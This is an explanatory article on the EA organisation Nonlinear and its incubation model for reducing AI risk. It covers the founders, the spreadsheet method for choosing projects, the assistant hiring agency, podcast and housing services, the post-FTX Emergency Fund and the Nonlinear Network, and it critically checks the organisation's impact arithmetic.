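# Nonlinear's incubation model and theory of change for reducing AI risk

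## What is Nonlinear, and how was it meant to reduce AI risk?

Nonlinear is a small organisation that works to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded it in 2021 to find useful projects that nobody was doing and start them, either by paying someone to do the work or by incubation. Incubation means helping founders start a new organisation by giving them an idea, mentoring and seed funding, which is money to operate on until the organisation can raise its own. Nonlinear is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It also shares longtermism, the view common in EA that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

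Woods announced the organisation on 18 March 2021 in *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. (Her byline there now reads Kat Spartz.) A single donor was then paying for everything. Woods was looking for research analysts, an executive assistant and a video editor for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, but was waiting to hire permanent staff until outsiders had commented on the plan.

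### The founders

Woods came from charity start-ups in global health. She and Joey Savoie had founded Charity Science, whose fundraising arm raised almost $400,000 for highly rated charities. The team then decided that founding a new charity might do more good than raising money for existing ones. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *How Did It All Start?* (2021), they spent six months researching which charity to found. They then founded Charity Science Health, which texted parents in India reminders about their children's vaccinations. They also gave an outside founder a $30,000 seed grant, an hour of mentoring a week and introductions to their contacts to start a charity from another idea on their list. That charity, Fortify Health, adds iron to flour, and it became the model for the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship.

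In the launch post, Woods described herself as a co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship. The incubator's own history places her on the original research project, but credits the full organisation to Savoie and Karolina Sarek and says Woods stayed on to lead Charity Science Health. The charity evaluator GiveWell, however, wrote in December 2019 that both Savoie and Woods (then Katherine Savoie) had left the health charity's operations for Charity Entrepreneurship. These accounts partly conflict, but all of them say Woods was involved at the start of the method that Nonlinear later borrowed.

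Charity Science Health had a mixed record. It received $200,000 in 2016 and $357,543 in 2017 through GiveWell's programme for promising new charities. In May 2019 GiveWell decided to stop funding it, because a rough estimate put the reminders at about seven times the cost-effectiveness of handing out cash, somewhat below what GiveWell had recently been funding, and it saw no standout operational success (GiveWell, 2019). It recommended a final grant of $214,425. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity Science Health* reports that the charity had sent reminders to 250,000 caregivers in seven Indian states by the time it merged with another charity in April 2020. According to a speaker's biography of Woods from the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, the charity helped vaccinate more than 200,000 children. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because GiveWell withdrew before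 any randomised trial had measured how many extra vaccinations the messages caused.

Emerson Spartz's background was in internet media. He started MuggleNet, a Harry Potter fan site, at 12, and his website credits him with more than twenty large viral-content sites after that. His company Dose had raised $35 million. He worked on Nonlinear part time while also investing in start-ups.

Neither founder had done technical AI safety research, so the first commenter on the launch post asked how they would judge which projects were worth doing. Woods replied that Nonlinear would stick to non-technical projects for now. She named five advisers who would vet its ideas, including Miles and the researcher Spencer Greenberg, and was assembling another board of machine-learning experts.

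### The causal chain

A theory of change is the chain of causes by which an organisation expects its activities to produce its goal. Woods did not lay Nonlinear's out in that form, so another commenter pieced it together from the post and asked whether it was accurate:

1. Analysts find and evaluate neglected projects that could do a lot of good.
2. Nonlinear makes the best ones happen, through grants, advocacy, public offers of money or incubation.
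3. The existence of those projects lowers existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

The commenter asked for a fuller version, perhaps a diagram, showing which audiences Nonlinear wanted to reach, what kinds of project it wanted to create and how those would reduce risk. But the commenter acknowledged that the short version might be enough for such a young organisation. After finding more on the website's About page, the commenter asked instead how much effort would go to AI safety rather than to existential risk in general or comparing causes, and whether Nonlinear would mostly make grants or mostly advise other people on what to do and where to donate.

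In the first step, the analysts would ask existing AI safety organisations what they wanted done, then score many ideas against fixed criteria in a spreadsheet, following Charity Entrepreneurship's method. Woods described the second step in the most detail, especially the public offers of money, and the third in the least. Her one worked example of a project was an agency to find personal assistants for leading AI safety experts. She argued that the field was short of talent and that making the existing experts more productive was one way around the shortage. This is meta work, which helps others reduce AI risk through activities such as hiring, funding or publicity, rather than doing research or policy directly. An assistant reduces AI risk only to the extent that the expert's own work does, so projects of this kind depend on somebody else's theory of change.

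Nonlinear's model could also do harm. One commenter worried that a naive or slapdash project might damage the reputation of everyone else working on AI risk. Woods wrote that she lost sleep over the possibility of doing accidental harm, and that the year before she had dropped a project because some experts were uneasy about it, even though their reasons had not convinced her. She intended to keep deferring to experts in such cases. This caution can lead an organisation looking for neglected ideas to reject some of them, since some ideas are neglected because experts dislike them.

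### Why requests for proposals

Nonlinear planned to rely mainly on grants and on requests for proposals (RFPs), which are public offers to pay whoever can best carry out a stated project. Woods made the case by asking readers to imagine a programme officer at a large foundation who has a good idea for making AI safer and plenty of money. The officer looks for an organisation to fund and finds none, or finds one team that doesn't seem competent. Quitting to run the project would waste the officer's position at the foundation, and persuading an existing organisation to take it on is socially awkward. Ordinary grantmaking doesn't help, because it is limited to projects that already exist.

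With an RFP, the officer can advertise the idea instead. Woods gave the example of offering up to $200,000 for the right team or teams. She expected replies from organisations that had not known a funder was interested, and from individuals who found the idea exciting. The advertisement would also spread the idea. Applicants would send a plan, a budget and some evidence of their competence. The funder would interview the strongest, choose one, and then check in between once a month and once a year. This takes far less management than running the project in-house.

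The point about ordinary grantmaking is a good one, though a commenter noted that the Long-Term Future Fund, an established EA grantmaker, was also interested in seeking out projects instead of waiting for applications. Woods's prediction that "people will come" once the offer is made is harder to accept. An RFP can attract capable people who lacked money or had not heard of the idea, but it does nothing about a shortage of capable people. The $200,000 was only an illustration. Woods had set no date for a first RFP and planned to raise money for particular ideas once the research had identified them.

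### Two bottlenecks and a tenfold goal

In a later profile for donors, from 2022 or after, Nonlinear made founders central to its plan. It said longtermism had plenty of funding but few charities to spend it, and plenty of talent but few charities to create jobs. Nonlinear planned to relieve both bottlenecks by launching "dozens of high impact charities", with the goal of multiplying the number of talented people working on longtermism by ten. It would research the best ideas, find founders for them, and connect those founders with mentors and money.

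The premise about money was common in the movement in 2021. Funds committed to EA causes had grown faster than the number of people able to use them, because of rising asset prices and the new fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Nonlinear used a simple calculation to show how much one founder could matter. It wrote that around 100 people were working to make AI safe, so a founder who employs 100 people new to AI safety doubles the field. This calculation is right only if none of those 100 would have joined the field anyway. A founder's counterfactual impact is the difference they make compared with what would have happened without them. If half of the new employees would have joined anyway, the field would have grown to 150 people without the founder, rather than the 200 it reaches with them. The founder's counterfactual impact is then 50 people, an increase of a third.

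The starting figure matters just as much, and it looks low. One estimate put the field in 2022 at about 400 full-time workers, 300 of them on technical research. The same estimator arrived at about 1,100 for 2025, made up of 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. These are rough numbers. They cover people at AI safety organisations and so miss academics who do such work elsewhere, while a member of one research centre on the list said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 staff really belonged there. Even so, the founder in Nonlinear's example shrinks quickly as the field grows:

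| People already in the field | Increase from 100 hires if none would have joined anyway | Increase if half would have joined anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nonlinear's figure) | 100% | 33% |
| 400 (2022 estimate) | 25% | 11% |
| 1,100 (2025 estimate) | 9% | 4% |

An organisation of 100 people would also be very unusual. The 2025 estimate is based on a little over 110 entries, which average about ten staff each. The largest, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has about 75. At ten staff each, it would take 90 new charities to grow a field of 100 people to 1,000, and every employee would have to be someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Three dozen charities would need 25 such people each. Nonlinear's goal also referred to longtermism as a whole, which includes more people than AI safety, so the requirement was higher.

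Later incubators give some idea of how hard it is to launch dozens of charities. Ben Snodin led a team that tried to incubate AI-risk projects at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded by two of Woods's former Charity Science colleagues. Rethink Priorities put about 2.5 staff-years into the effort over eight months, according to an audio version of Snodin's post on The Nonlinear Library, Nonlinear's podcast feed. By then it was running one project itself and was close to launching another. At that rate, two dozen projects would take about 30 staff-years. Catalyze Impact moved faster, with eleven young organisations in its London programme in the winter of 2024/25, though only some had found initial funding by the time it introduced them.

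### What an earlier incubator had found

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project provides a direct test of Nonlinear's diagnosis. It ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder, and tried several ways of helping people start longtermist organisations. A few months after Nonlinear's launch, the project's leaders reported the results in *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* (Kagan, Leung and Clifford, 2021). They agreed with Nonlinear that longtermism needed more organisations and that the existing community was unlikely to produce them unaided, but disagreed about what was missing.

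Founders were one shortage. Many talented people were interested, as Nonlinear held, but very few were ready to found and run an organisation. More than 250 people answered the project's survey, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermism. A ten-week fellowship for ten people cost about $80,000. Seven groups pitched for seed funding at the end and three received offers, but only one person took the money and carried on with the project. Funders did not fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work unsupervised, and preferred short grants with frequent check-ins.

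Ideas were also in short supply. Existing lists contained hardly any that were worked out in detail and widely supported, and most of the experts the team consulted thought the best idea depended on who was available to pursue it. The team picked 15 promising ideas, looked for a respected adviser for each and approached possible founders. Only one idea reached the stage where its adviser assessed candidates. Some advisers lost enthusiasm, and some ideas needed more development or support than a project with an uncertain future could offer.

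The same pilot provides the best evidence for Woods's case for RFPs. Of the 50 potential founders the team contacted, 90% replied and 24% applied to lead a project that someone else had thought of. But the team lacked an idea developed enough to hand over, which makes Nonlinear's research step look more important than its funding.

These pilots were small, and not everyone accepted the lessons drawn from them. Forum user An1lam objected that the programme had not been very entrepreneurial and had ended up resembling ordinary EA activities. If so, a bolder programme might have attracted stronger founders. Kagan and colleagues replied that copying ordinary start-up practice would not quite work because a failed project in this area can do real damage.

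They told potential successors that they were keenest on incubators with a narrow purpose, such as supporting medium-sized meta projects or a single cause. They said they would be sceptical of any incubator whose team lacked experience in the area where it planned to start projects. Woods had unusual experience in starting charities but little in AI safety. When she later announced that Nonlinear would launch a longtermist incubator, she said it was because of her time at Charity Entrepreneurship and because nobody else was moving forward with the idea.

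## How did Nonlinear pick ideas and incubate founders?

Nonlinear took its method for choosing projects from Charity Entrepreneurship, but the method goes back to Charity Science Health, which Woods had run. In *Using a Spreadsheet to Make Good Decisions*, Wildeford (2016) listed ten steps that he and the charity's team had used for years, both to make personal choices such as where to live and to decide to create the charity. He thought the method was underused rather than new.

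### The spreadsheet method

In *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*, Woods gave a version with five steps:

1. Collect as many ideas as possible and give each one a row in a spreadsheet.
2. Choose the criteria for judging them, such as cost-effectiveness or indirect benefits, and give each criterion a column.
3. Gather information on how well each idea meets each criterion.
4. Try to destroy the ideas, by looking for evidence against them or for a single consideration that rules them out.
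5. Compare the ideas that survive and work out how to make them happen.

Wildeford's longer list also includes weighting the criteria, making a quick first ranking by intuition, and researching the leading options in repeated rounds. Charity Entrepreneurship calls its formal version a weighted factor model. Its researchers choose three to twelve criteria in advance, ask the same questions about every idea, and normally multiply each score by its criterion's weight. Some scores are hard numbers, such as population size, and others are ratings out of ten.

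The table below is an illustration. The ideas, scores and weights are invented and do not come from Nonlinear.

| Idea | Effect on AI risk if it works | Ease of carrying out | Neglect by others | Safety from accidental harm | Total with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 | Total with weights 5, 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast of AI safety writing | 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 64 | 58 |
| Agency for researchers' assistants | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 61 | 60 |
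| Public campaign about AI risk | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 59 | 65 |

With the first set of weights, the podcast ranks first and the campaign last. Moving one point of weight from ease to effect reverses the order, with no new information about any of the three. The campaign's high score for effect also largely makes up for its poor score for safety. A project that might do serious damage needs a veto rather than a low score in one column, and Nonlinear's fourth step provides one.

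Charity Entrepreneurship's researchers collected about 300 ideas for each cause and spent around 20 minutes on each idea, five minutes on each of four methods: a weighted factor model, a rough cost-effectiveness estimate, expert opinion, and "informed consideration", which is open-ended research into softer evidence that does not fit the other three. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* warns that cost-effectiveness estimates are prone to error. At the next stage, described in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Prioritizing Ideas*, researchers ranked about a hundred ideas and studied the top part of the list more closely, without ruling any out completely. Nonlinear's fourth step is harsher, which makes sense in a field where a bad project can hurt other people's work.

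Nonlinear also planned to do much less research than Charity Entrepreneurship. Woods promised "hundreds of hours" of evaluation, while Charity Entrepreneurship spends thousands of hours a year finding its ideas, according to EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation.

### Scoring where results are hard to measure

Charity Entrepreneurship developed its process for causes where an analyst can often fill in the most important column from evidence. *Presenting nine new charities* gives an example. It was published by AIM (Ambitious Impact), which now runs the Charity Entrepreneurship programme. One of the nine, Notify Health, planned to send reminders about children's vaccinations in sub-Saharan Africa, much as Woods's charity had done in India. It could cite several randomised trials, three systematic reviews, and a GiveWell model that estimated a cost in India of roughly $4,400 per child's death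 averted. Its own target was under $4,000. If it misses that target, an evaluator can find out and stop funding it, as GiveWell did with Charity Science Health.

Nobody can count the AI catastrophes a project has prevented, so its score for effect on AI risk is the scorer's opinion about how AI will develop and which research will matter. Later results do little to correct that opinion. One commenter on Nonlinear's launch post guessed that feedback on technical safety research might take two years or more. Even then, that feedback would mostly show whether the research had met its own goals.

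Meta projects have intermediate results that are easier to measure. FarmKind, another of AIM's nine, raises money for animal charities and judges itself by how much it brings in that the charities would not otherwise have received. A hiring agency can count the people it places and the hours it saves. Such figures can show which of two agencies is better run, but not whether either is a better use of money than a campaign for AI regulation. For AI safety, the spreadsheet is useful for discarding weak ideas and making analysts write down their assumptions, but its totals are a poor guide to how much good each surviving idea would do.

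### The expertise objection

If the important scores depend on judgement, the people scoring need to know the field. The commenter who raised the founders' lack of a technical background suggested adding a co-founder or full-time researcher who had one. Woods kept to non-technical projects and was studying machine learning so that she could talk to experts more easily, but she was "very far" from being able to contribute to it. She planned to hire full-time researchers later.

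Another commenter suggested that established research organisations could advise on what needed doing, and Nonlinear could do the "grunt work" of making it happen. Woods said Nonlinear already planned to ask those organisations for ideas, but would still check each idea itself before launching it.

The advisory board was a further safeguard. Jonas Vollmer, Alex Zhu and David Moss sat on it with Miles and Greenberg, and Woods wanted to add people from all the major safety organisations and schools of thought. A commenter supported her habit of deferring to worried experts by citing the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning groups each consider a project that would damage the whole field, only one has to overestimate its value and go ahead for the damage to happen. A group that is more enthusiastic than all the others therefore has a reason to hold back.

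These replies answer part of the objection. Running a recruitment agency or a podcast takes little knowledge of machine learning, and advisers can catch obvious mistakes. But somebody still has to decide whose research deserves an assistant, and that is a technical judgement even when the project is not technical. Canvassing is also biased, because existing organisations mostly know what would help them do more of what they already do. It works well for finding demand for support services but poorly for finding work that no existing organisation has thought of.

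### A hiring agency for personal assistants

Nonlinear's first fully described attempt at incubation was an agency for researchers' assistants, which Woods had mentioned at launch as an idea to look into. On 17 January 2022, Woods published *EA needs a hiring agency and Nonlinear will fund you to start one*, a request for founders, or public call for people to start a specific organisation that Nonlinear had already chosen. Applications closed two weeks later.

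The agency would take over most of the hiring work. Its staff would discuss the role with the employer, write and circulate the advertisement, run the first interviews and test tasks, and pass on the best few candidates. Woods wrote that a hire often takes more than 200 hours and that an agency could cut the employer's share from several full-time weeks to an afternoon. She also expected specialists to find better people, and candidates to save time by applying for several jobs at once.

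Nonlinear's researchers chose to start with personal assistants for two reasons besides the value of a researcher's time. Organisations usually have somebody who knows how to hire, but individual researchers often don't know how and may never try, so a recruiter helps them more. Most people also want similar qualities in an assistant, such as initiative and conscientiousness, so the recruiter could improve with practice and reuse the same contacts. The agency would later recruit for other roles, including operations staff and engineers.

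Woods also checked who was already doing this. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative hired assistants for longtermists, but only at a few academic institutes. CampusPA supplied people in EA with remote assistants only, which many clients would not accept. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had given up recruiting to focus on other things. Niel Bowerman, who worked there, told Nonlinear he would be glad to see someone else take it on. Ordinary recruitment firms lacked contacts in EA. This part of the research is convincing because Nonlinear asked two of the possible competitors about their plans.

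The founder would receive up to a year's salary as seed funding. Woods gave a range of $30,000 to $150,000, depending on experience, need and the number of good candidates. She and Emerson Spartz would mentor the founder, daily at first and then gradually less often. The mentoring might last only a month for an experienced recruiter and up to six months for a beginner. Applicants could be recent school-leavers, because the most important qualities were "grit, altruism, and intelligence".

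The launch plan's requests for proposals were meant for competent teams that needed little supervision, but here Nonlinear was prepared to take one inexperienced person and teach them to run an organisation. This widened the pool of possible founders, but it took much more of Woods's and Spartz's time and made the result depend on how well they could teach.

### Are ten assistants worth one researcher?

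Woods asked readers to imagine adding another Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky or Chris Olah, three well-known figures in AI safety. In what she called an "extremely oversimplified example", an assistant raises a researcher's output by 10%, so giving one to each of the top ten researchers adds as much output as one more top researcher.

The arithmetic is right, since ten gains of 10% add up to the average output of one of those ten people. The 10% is an assumption, but not an extravagant one. A researcher who does 30 hours of research a week would need to do three more. If briefing and checking the assistant takes an hour, the assistant has to take over four hours of the researcher's other work. The 80,000 Hours argument that Woods quoted assumes a much larger gain, with each hour of the assistant's time adding an hour of the researcher's. An assistant working 40 hours a week would then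 add 40 hours of research, but few researchers have that many hours of chores to hand over.

The example also assumes that the extra hours are as productive as the old ones. They will be if the researcher is limited by time, but they will be less productive if the limit is concentration or good ideas. Making ten researchers faster is also not quite the same as adding an eleventh, who might have pursued an idea that none of the ten believed in.

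The agency's counterfactual impact is smaller than the assistants' impact, since some researchers would have found an assistant without it. If four of the ten would have done so, the agency has added 0.6 of a researcher. Woods expected many of the assistants to come from EA, so the value of the work they would otherwise have done must also be subtracted. At an assumed salary of $50,000, ten assistants cost $500,000 a year. That could be a good price if no more researchers of the same quality are available, but a bad one if good researchers are out of work for lack of grants.

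### What became of the agency

On 29 April 2022 Woods reported that Nonlinear had found "three stellar people to incubate". A month later one of them, who posted as Lee McC, asked to speak to people who had hired or worked as assistants. Woods later added a note at the top of the request saying the assistant agency now existed. Nonlinear also had $15,000 from Open Philanthropy towards the incubation.

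The agency Nonlinear incubated was probably High Impact Recruitment, although the evidence is only its timing and purpose. High Impact Recruitment wanted to be a "trusted hiring arm" for EA. It found and vetted candidates, with a focus on longtermist projects, and advised organisations on how to hire. It didn't describe a special service for personal assistants. Nonlinear's donor profile lists an "EA Hiring Agency" that helps organisations hire, and it doesn't mention assistants either. The founders seem to have moved quickly to general recruitment, which Woods had planned as the second stage, and away from assistants, which Nonlinear's researchers had thought was the strongest case.

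Late in 2022, High Impact Recruitment wrote that it had spent six months helping small EA organisations hire and could not take on more clients until 2023. It also offered free two-hour consultations to organisations less than five years old, for a master's student's research into how they hired. But FTX, a large source of EA money, had just collapsed, and the agency acknowledged that many organisations had paused their hiring plans.

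There is little sign of it after that. In April 2023 a forum user asked Lee McC how the project was going and got no public answer. In January 2026 another user, who was thinking of starting a similar service, wrote that "it looks like nothing stuck" and asked Woods what had gone wrong. This user still saw small organisations that lacked the staff to follow up with candidates or run structured interviews.

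So the need Nonlinear identified seems to have been real and lasting, which counts in favour of its research. The agency most likely disappeared because a need for help with hiring does not guarantee a steady income, especially when most clients depend on grants from the same few funders. Tälist, a for-profit recruitment agency for makers of alternative proteins, had a similar experience. Its founders decided that ordinary recruitment could have only limited impact and instead built a matching platform, which contributed to more than 200 placements in 2024. A downturn in the industry then made it impossible to survive on fees from employers, and the founders turned their job board into a nonprofit.

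### How other incubators do it

Nonlinear picked an idea and then advertised for someone to carry it out. Charity Entrepreneurship first admits a group of promising founders, then trains them together and lets them try out ideas and partners before they commit. *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare*, Charity Entrepreneurship's page for the round that begins in February 2027, describes an application with up to ten hours of written questions, test tasks and interviews. Those accepted get nine weeks of full-time training, money for living costs, and a co-founder they have already worked with on real projects. About 95% of the resulting projects receive seed funding, recently between $150,000 and $190,000 each.

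The programme has launched more than 50 charities since 2018, and they have raised over $68 million. It launched nine charities in early 2024, compared with an average of five in earlier rounds, and in 2025 Ambitious Impact was planning to go from 12 launches a year to more than 20. These totals show that the method can produce new organisations repeatedly, which Nonlinear's single call for founders could not show, but they don't show how many of the charities are still running or are cost-effective.

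Charity Entrepreneurship's emphasis on co-founders comes from experience. It wrote in a job notice, *Talent and Recruitment Manager (or Director)*, that the quality of the founding team had been the best predictor of a charity's impact, and that finding good founders among thousands of applicants was one of its biggest bottlenecks. By contrast, most of Nonlinear's published reasoning was about the idea, and it gave itself two weeks to attract founders. In its coming animal welfare round, Charity Entrepreneurship will for the first time let founders work out their own answer to a problem its researchers have picked, with three extra months of paid time to develop it.

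Catalyze Impact, the incubator behind the eleven young AI safety organisations in London, goes further by letting founders bring their own ideas. Its founder, Alexandra Bos, had regular coaching calls with Woods and found them very helpful. But when Bos first described her plans, which then focused on supporting independent researchers, she saw no real similarity with Nonlinear beyond the word "incubator".

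The difference shows in Catalyze's eleven organisations. Most do technical work, and several founders had relevant experience. TamperSec, whose founder had a decade in product development and a background in hardware security, was building a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips. Luthien was turning research on AI control (keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to misbehave) into software that companies could use. Others planned to automate safety research or protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Each organisation was seeking between $50,000 and $2 million. Much of the expertise objection doesn't apply to Catalyze, because it has to recognise good technical projects but doesn't have to invent them.

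According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Catalyze chose the eleven from more than 200 applicants, and participants estimated that the programme had put them 11 months ahead on average. The founders were guessing how they would have fared without the programme, and some had other help. For instance, three other programmes and funders also backed TamperSec.

Several of the eleven start-ups set targets with deadlines that have now passed. TamperSec wanted a product on the market in 2025, and Aintelope, which simulates animal-like instincts in AI agents, hoped to publish two or three papers by the end of that year. There seems to be no public tally of how many met their targets or are still operating. Catalyze has shown that an incubator can quickly assemble a group of technical AI safety start-ups, but it isn't yet clear how many will last.

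## Why did support services and funder networks come to the fore?

Charity Entrepreneurship and Catalyze produce new organisations in batches. Nonlinear helped start a hiring agency, but most of the other projects it announced from late 2021 were services it ran itself or ways to connect donors with applicants. These were cheap enough for a small team to run, and they didn't require Nonlinear to decide which AI research mattered most. Then FTX collapsed in November 2022, and many projects that already had founders were left without money.

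### From a podcast to prizes

The Nonlinear Library, which began in October 2021, used text-to-speech software to turn posts from the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum into podcast episodes. *Listen to more EA content with The Nonlinear Library* (Woods, 2021) describes its theory of change: research leads to better conclusions, people learn about those conclusions, and they then make better decisions. The Library worked on the second step by getting more people to take in existing research.

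Woods illustrated the benefit with invented numbers. A researcher spends 100 hours on a report, and each of its 100 readers does $1,000 worth of good. An hour of promotion brings in 100 more readers, and the podcast adds 100 listeners with almost no extra work. The total is now $300,000 of good for 101 hours' work, nearly three times as much per hour as before. The podcast only adds this value if its listeners would not have read the report anyway. At least one listener did benefit, writing after three months that the Library had replaced less worthwhile listening and added 10 to 20 hours of material a week.

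The Library also didn't depend on predicting which posts would matter most. A few posts are worth far more than the rest, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance, but a service that converts all the popular posts will include most of them. It was also cheap, at about $1 an episode by Woods's estimate, compared with at least $30 for a human reader. The Nonlinear Fund's *The Nonlinear Library* lists 4,976 episodes on Castbox, which at those prices would cost about $5,000 with software or $150,000 with human readers. By comparison, the lowest salary Nonlinear offered the founder of its hiring agency was $30,000. Woods used the term "passive impact" for projects like this, which keep producing benefits with little upkeep once the initial work is done.

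Nonlinear converted posts without asking authors for permission, but let them opt out. Woods argued that more than 99.9% would be thrilled to have a larger audience and that fewer than 0.01% would mind. One author who objected pointed out that the EA Forum didn't have 10,000 authors, so a single objection disproved the second figure. Others worried about breaking copyright law on a large scale and suggested a consent box for people to tick when they posted. Automatic conversion made the Library cheap to produce and nearly complete, but authors who disliked it had to opt out.

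The EA Forum later introduced its own narrations, with advice from Nonlinear, and called them "Nonlinear Library 2.0". On 26 September 2024 Nonlinear stopped publishing episodes because, with official audio on the forums, the Library no longer had any counterfactual impact. The forums' decision to offer audio is good evidence that Nonlinear had found a real gap, but Nonlinear deserves less credit if the Library mainly brought forward something the forums would have done anyway.

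*EA Houses* (Woods, 2022) launched a spreadsheet connecting people in EA who had spare rooms with people who needed somewhere to stay. Hosts listed a room, guests wrote to them, and the host chose whoever would do the most good with the space. A host who couldn't afford a $50,000 grant might still free somebody from a job they held only to pay rent. But one commenter thought the Long-Term Future Fund would already pay for all of Woods's examples if the guest was reasonably promising. The scheme also attracted people it wasn't mainly designed for. *EA Houses: a Positive Testimonial* is by a guest who had no EA job and was trying out cities to live in.

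In January 2024 Woods said that a few people had told her they used EA Houses a lot, but that it took so little to maintain that measuring its use wasn't worthwhile. That's a fair reason to leave it online, but without measurement nobody knows how much useful work the rooms made possible. Two hosts wrote in September and October 2025 that they had enjoyed putting people up, and one added that the review form was still broken.

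Nonlinear's prize platform, Superlinear, was running by September 2022. Emerson Spartz had tested the approach in November 2021 by offering $1,000 for a good bounty idea. Superlinear let people enter competitions, suggest new ones or add money to existing prizes. Nonlinear planned to let at least ten outsiders each use up to $50,000 of the platform's $500,000 fund to create prizes. *The $100,000 Truman Prize* (Drew Spartz, 2022) offered $5,000 to $10,000 to people who had given up credit for their work so that it could do more good. Because much of that work had to stay private, a committee member and two people chosen by that member would check each case and sign the award.

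Superlinear came closest to the requests for proposals in Nonlinear's launch plan. But a prize pays out only after the work is done, and a founder can't hire staff with money they might not win. Prizes work better for small tasks. *Announcing the most important century writing prize*, for example, promised $500 for every entry that engaged seriously with its question.

Nonlinear extended the argument for giving researchers assistants to other kinds of support through the Nonlinear Support Fund, which helped people in AI safety pay for therapy, child care, books, courses and professional advice. Nonlinear paid everyone who met its criteria, in order of application, so it didn't have to compare one person's work with another's. Applicants could not claim for services their employer already covered, and those who wanted therapy or child care had to earn less than $100,000. Both rules roughly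 tested for counterfactual impact by screening out people who would probably have had the service anyway.

### Why "Fund" left the name

A forum user noticed that Nonlinear's website listed mostly general EA support projects and asked whether the organization still focused on AI safety. Drew Spartz, who had joined Nonlinear full time in April 2022, replied that it had gone back and forth between AI safety and existential risk more generally. It had dropped "Fund" from its name because it wanted to launch its own projects, such as the Library, as well as fund other people's.

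Nonlinear's launch plan already included incubating ideas in-house, and its one worked example was a service to find assistants. The services of 2021 and 2022 were therefore a change of emphasis, from paying others to do the work to doing it itself. Nonlinear also broadened its use of "incubated" to cover projects it ran itself, listing the Library and EA Houses among its incubated ideas in its donor profile.

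Nonlinear changed strategy with the funder network that followed in 2023. Under the launch plan, its researchers would identify the best ideas and then find people and money for them. In the network, applicants brought the ideas and donors chose between them, so Nonlinear no longer had to do the hardest part of its original job, judging which projects would reduce AI risk.

### The Emergency Fund

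The change began when many longtermist projects could no longer count on money promised by the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm. On 13 November 2022, Nonlinear offered them bridge grants of under $10,000 each to keep them going until larger funding arrived. The application form took less than ten minutes. The money would come from Nonlinear's budget, its founders and other donors, with none from FTX.

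An intern who helped run the fund later wrote that about 40 people had applied and Nonlinear had so far approved about ten of the most urgent requests. About eight applicants needed an answer within a week, one of them in under three days.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then put Nonlinear in touch with a few dozen donors. Nonlinear asked applicants for consent and shared their applications with around 30 donors, who discussed them in a group chat and worked together on background checks. Some donors, including Alexander, looked at Nonlinear's recommendations and then left the decisions to Nonlinear, while others made their own. The donors gave roughly $500,000 in total.

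Nonlinear estimated that sharing the applications had possibly led to four times as many people getting money and "10 times more donations" than if it had kept them to itself. If that means ten times as much money, Nonlinear thought it would have raised only about $50,000 without sharing. That amount is plausible for an organisation making grants of under $10,000 from its own budget, since it equals ten grants of $5,000. If four times as many people received ten times as much money, the average grant was two and a half times as large.

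The $450,000 wasn't all extra money for AI safety and other causes, because some of the donors would have given their money to something else and some applicants would have found it elsewhere. Days after Nonlinear's announcement, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. But Open Philanthropy could only reply to donors who might contribute more than $250,000, which was half of what Nonlinear's 30 or so donors gave in total. The Emergency Fund gave smaller donors a way to help and could respond quickly to people who were about to run out of money.

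### How the Nonlinear Network worked

In spring 2023 Nonlinear turned this arrangement into the Nonlinear Network, a group of funders who saw the same applications and decided separately what to fund. Nonlinear had spoken to dozens of people who earn to give, meaning they take well-paid work in order to donate. Many wanted to support AI safety but didn't know where to find projects. Would-be applicants often knew of only one or two funders, and many gave up before starting because raising money seemed too hard.

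Nonlinear's *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* explained that applicants could paste in an application they had already written for another funder, even if they were still waiting for an answer. They could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to several million, for technical or non-technical work. Donors applied to join and were to receive a database of projects in their areas of interest. They could contact applicants directly or ask Nonlinear to help, and they didn't have to send rejections. The list of funders grew from about 30 to about 50, and Nonlinear extended the deadline by a week, to 24 May, because the original clashed with a major machine-learning conference's deadline.

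A prospective funder's interview notes on a Manifold Markets page give one applicant's reasons for using the Network. He was starting a master's degree at Stanford, where he had founded an AI safety group, and wanted money for research. He liked the simple form and the chance to meet a wider range of funders, and the deadline came at the right time. But existing funders had not overlooked him. He already had a grant from Open Philanthropy for building up the field and had previously had one from an EA fund.

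### The case for more judges

Nonlinear's main argument was that funders' judgements are noisy, so the same application might succeed with one reviewer and fail with another. Engineers know why bridges stand up, so a few experts can judge who is good at building them. Start-ups are harder to predict, and most bets fail even at Y Combinator, a leading incubator. Charities are harder still, because a company eventually makes money or doesn't, but nobody can be sure how much good a charity has done. Nonlinear added that often only one person at a large EA funder reviewed an application, and that person might be tired or know little about the subject.

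Funders also differ in their values and in the kinds of talent they recognise. Many are based in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and big ones may not have time for small grants. If a good project can go unfunded for any of these reasons, showing it to more funders gives it a better chance.

But a harmful project also gets more chances. Suppose each donor has a 30% chance of backing a particular good project and a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a particular harmful one, and that each donor decides independently. These percentages are invented, but they show what happens when a single yes is enough:

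| Donors who read the application | Chance that someone funds the good project | Chance that someone funds the harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 79% |

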